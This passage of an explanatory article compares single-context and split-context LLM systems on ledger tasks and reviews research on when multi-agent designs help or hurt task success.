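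The best size may vary between models in ways such a simple formula cannot predict. Sinha and colleagues had models do a fixed number of additions in one conversation and varied how many they did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very small or very large turns and badly with medium ones.

### A test on real runs

Anchan and Sen then tested the model with gpt-oss-20b on generated ledgers. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000, and some transactions refer to earlier ones only by their identifier. To release a hold, for example, gpt-oss-20b has to use the amount that an earlier transaction set aside. Each transaction again added about 400 tokens, including padding.

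One system kept the whole ledger in a single conversation and made one call per transaction. The other started a new conversation every five transactions, using a note with the current balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions.

As the single conversation grew, the transaction failure rate rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. This rise is much steeper than in the test with irrelevant prose, probably because the model now needed the earlier text. It also includes the effect of the model having its own past errors in context.

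The test of the handoff tax used 100 other ledgers. After twelve transactions, the next five were run twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one that started from a note. Steps that started from the note failed less often (2.0% against 5.2%) because their context was much shorter. After adjustment for the difference in length, the estimated total tax was 0.036 per handoff, with an uncertainty range of −0.10 to 0.18, so the data can't rule out a tax of zero.

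From these measurements, they predicted a crossover at 10 transactions and a success rate for each system at 20, 50 and 100. They then compared the predictions with 100 ledgers of each length:

| Transactions | One context, predicted | One context, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

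The split system did better than the single context at every length, and every forecast was within 9 percentage points of the result. A ledger counted as right if the model made every change to the balance correctly and every note preserved the balance. This measure left out percentage fees, because a balance that is already wrong makes every later fee wrong too. The split system got the final balance exactly right, which is a stricter test, on 64%, 18% and 10% of ledgers, compared with 49%, 4% and 0% for the single context.

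### What the test leaves open

All three ledger lengths were above the predicted crossover, so the experiment confirms which system does better on long ledgers but not where the advantage begins. Resampling the data gave a range of 6 to 27 transactions for the crossover. Runs of 5 to 15 transactions would test the prediction directly. Anchan and Sen's measurements imply a best chunk size of about 4.8, but they tried only one size in the full runs, so they did not test the square-root formula either.

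The forecasts were not entirely blind. Their inputs came only from single-context and handoff runs, but Anchan and Sen chose the method of analysis after all the runs were complete.

The budgets were equal only per step. Each transaction call could generate up to 512 tokens, and the notes were extra. At 20 transactions, the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single conversation (1,611 against 806), but at 100 the totals were almost the same. But the single conversation read more input because every call reread the history. At 100 transactions, it read 2.0 million tokens per ledger, compared with 0.2 million for the split system.

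The test also used one small model at a low reasoning setting. A stronger model might lose much less accuracy as its context grows, which would move the crossover to longer ledgers. Splitting helped, but the split system still failed on nine out of ten of the longest ledgers.

### How well this explains the conflict

In Anchan and Sen's account, handoffs mostly do harm on multi-hop questions because the contexts are short, so a fresh call avoids little attention tax. Long price tables impose a larger tax, which a good split can remove. GPT-4o gains nothing from splitting because its steps fail even in a short context. The account also applies to MAKER, which lost almost nothing at its million handoffs because it passed on the exact position of every disk.

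The account fits Tran and Kiela's results well. For the price tables it is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how GPT-5's accuracy on that task changes with length, and the expert design also changed several other things.

Shorter contexts can't explain self-consistency's good results, because voting doesn't shorten the context of any call. Anchan and Sen compare several votes with one call that reasons for as many tokens as all the votes combined. With a large enough budget, voting leaves only the errors that the votes share, and longer reasoning leaves only the errors that the model makes at any length, so the method with fewer such errors is more accurate.

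In one example, a step fails 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between attempts. If the correlation comes from occasional errors that all attempts share, unlimited votes would leave an error rate of 0.7%. Other patterns of error with the same correlation could leave up to 3.1%. Voting is therefore the better use of a large budget if longer reasoning would leave more than 3.1% of attempts wrong.

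Reasoning can work better than voting on simple repeated steps. Sinha and colleagues tested both on Gemma3-12B, with enough votes to match the number of tokens in its chain of thought. Chain of thought improved the model's running totals much more than voting, which helped only slightly.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

The largest comparison of this kind is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested 260 combinations of model, task and design. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In one, the agents worked independently and software joined their outputs. The others added a coordinator, discussion between agents, or both. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over the models:

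| Task | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%, which obscures how much the results varied among them. The small differences on software bugs and command-line tasks mean little, because those tests used only 20 tasks for each combination.

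Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines what they find. In the *Minecraft* task, each action depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. The multi-agent system assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third did anything necessary, and the messages between agents used tokens that they needed for reasoning.

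Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results, and it suggests that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less to gain and coordination still adds overhead. This threshold is a rough guide. The table shows that one multi-agent design helped on office tasks, where a single agent is already well above the threshold, and that adding a coordinator hurt on command-line tasks, where a single agent is below it. The threshold also depends on the estimated effect of the number of agents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

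The statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in combinations not used to fit it. A simpler version, based only on the language model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%. The full version was more useful for choosing between designs, and it picked the best one in 87% of unseen cases.

Computation was unequal in this comparison too. The researchers matched the maximum number of reasoning rounds, but the multi-agent designs used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Some of the gain in financial analysis may come from the extra computation.

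The benefit of using several agents may also come from shorter contexts. Anchan and Sen point out that when a task has independent branches, a single agent could get the same benefit by clearing its context between them. The single agent in Kim and colleagues' experiment kept one continuous history, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of starting with a fresh context.
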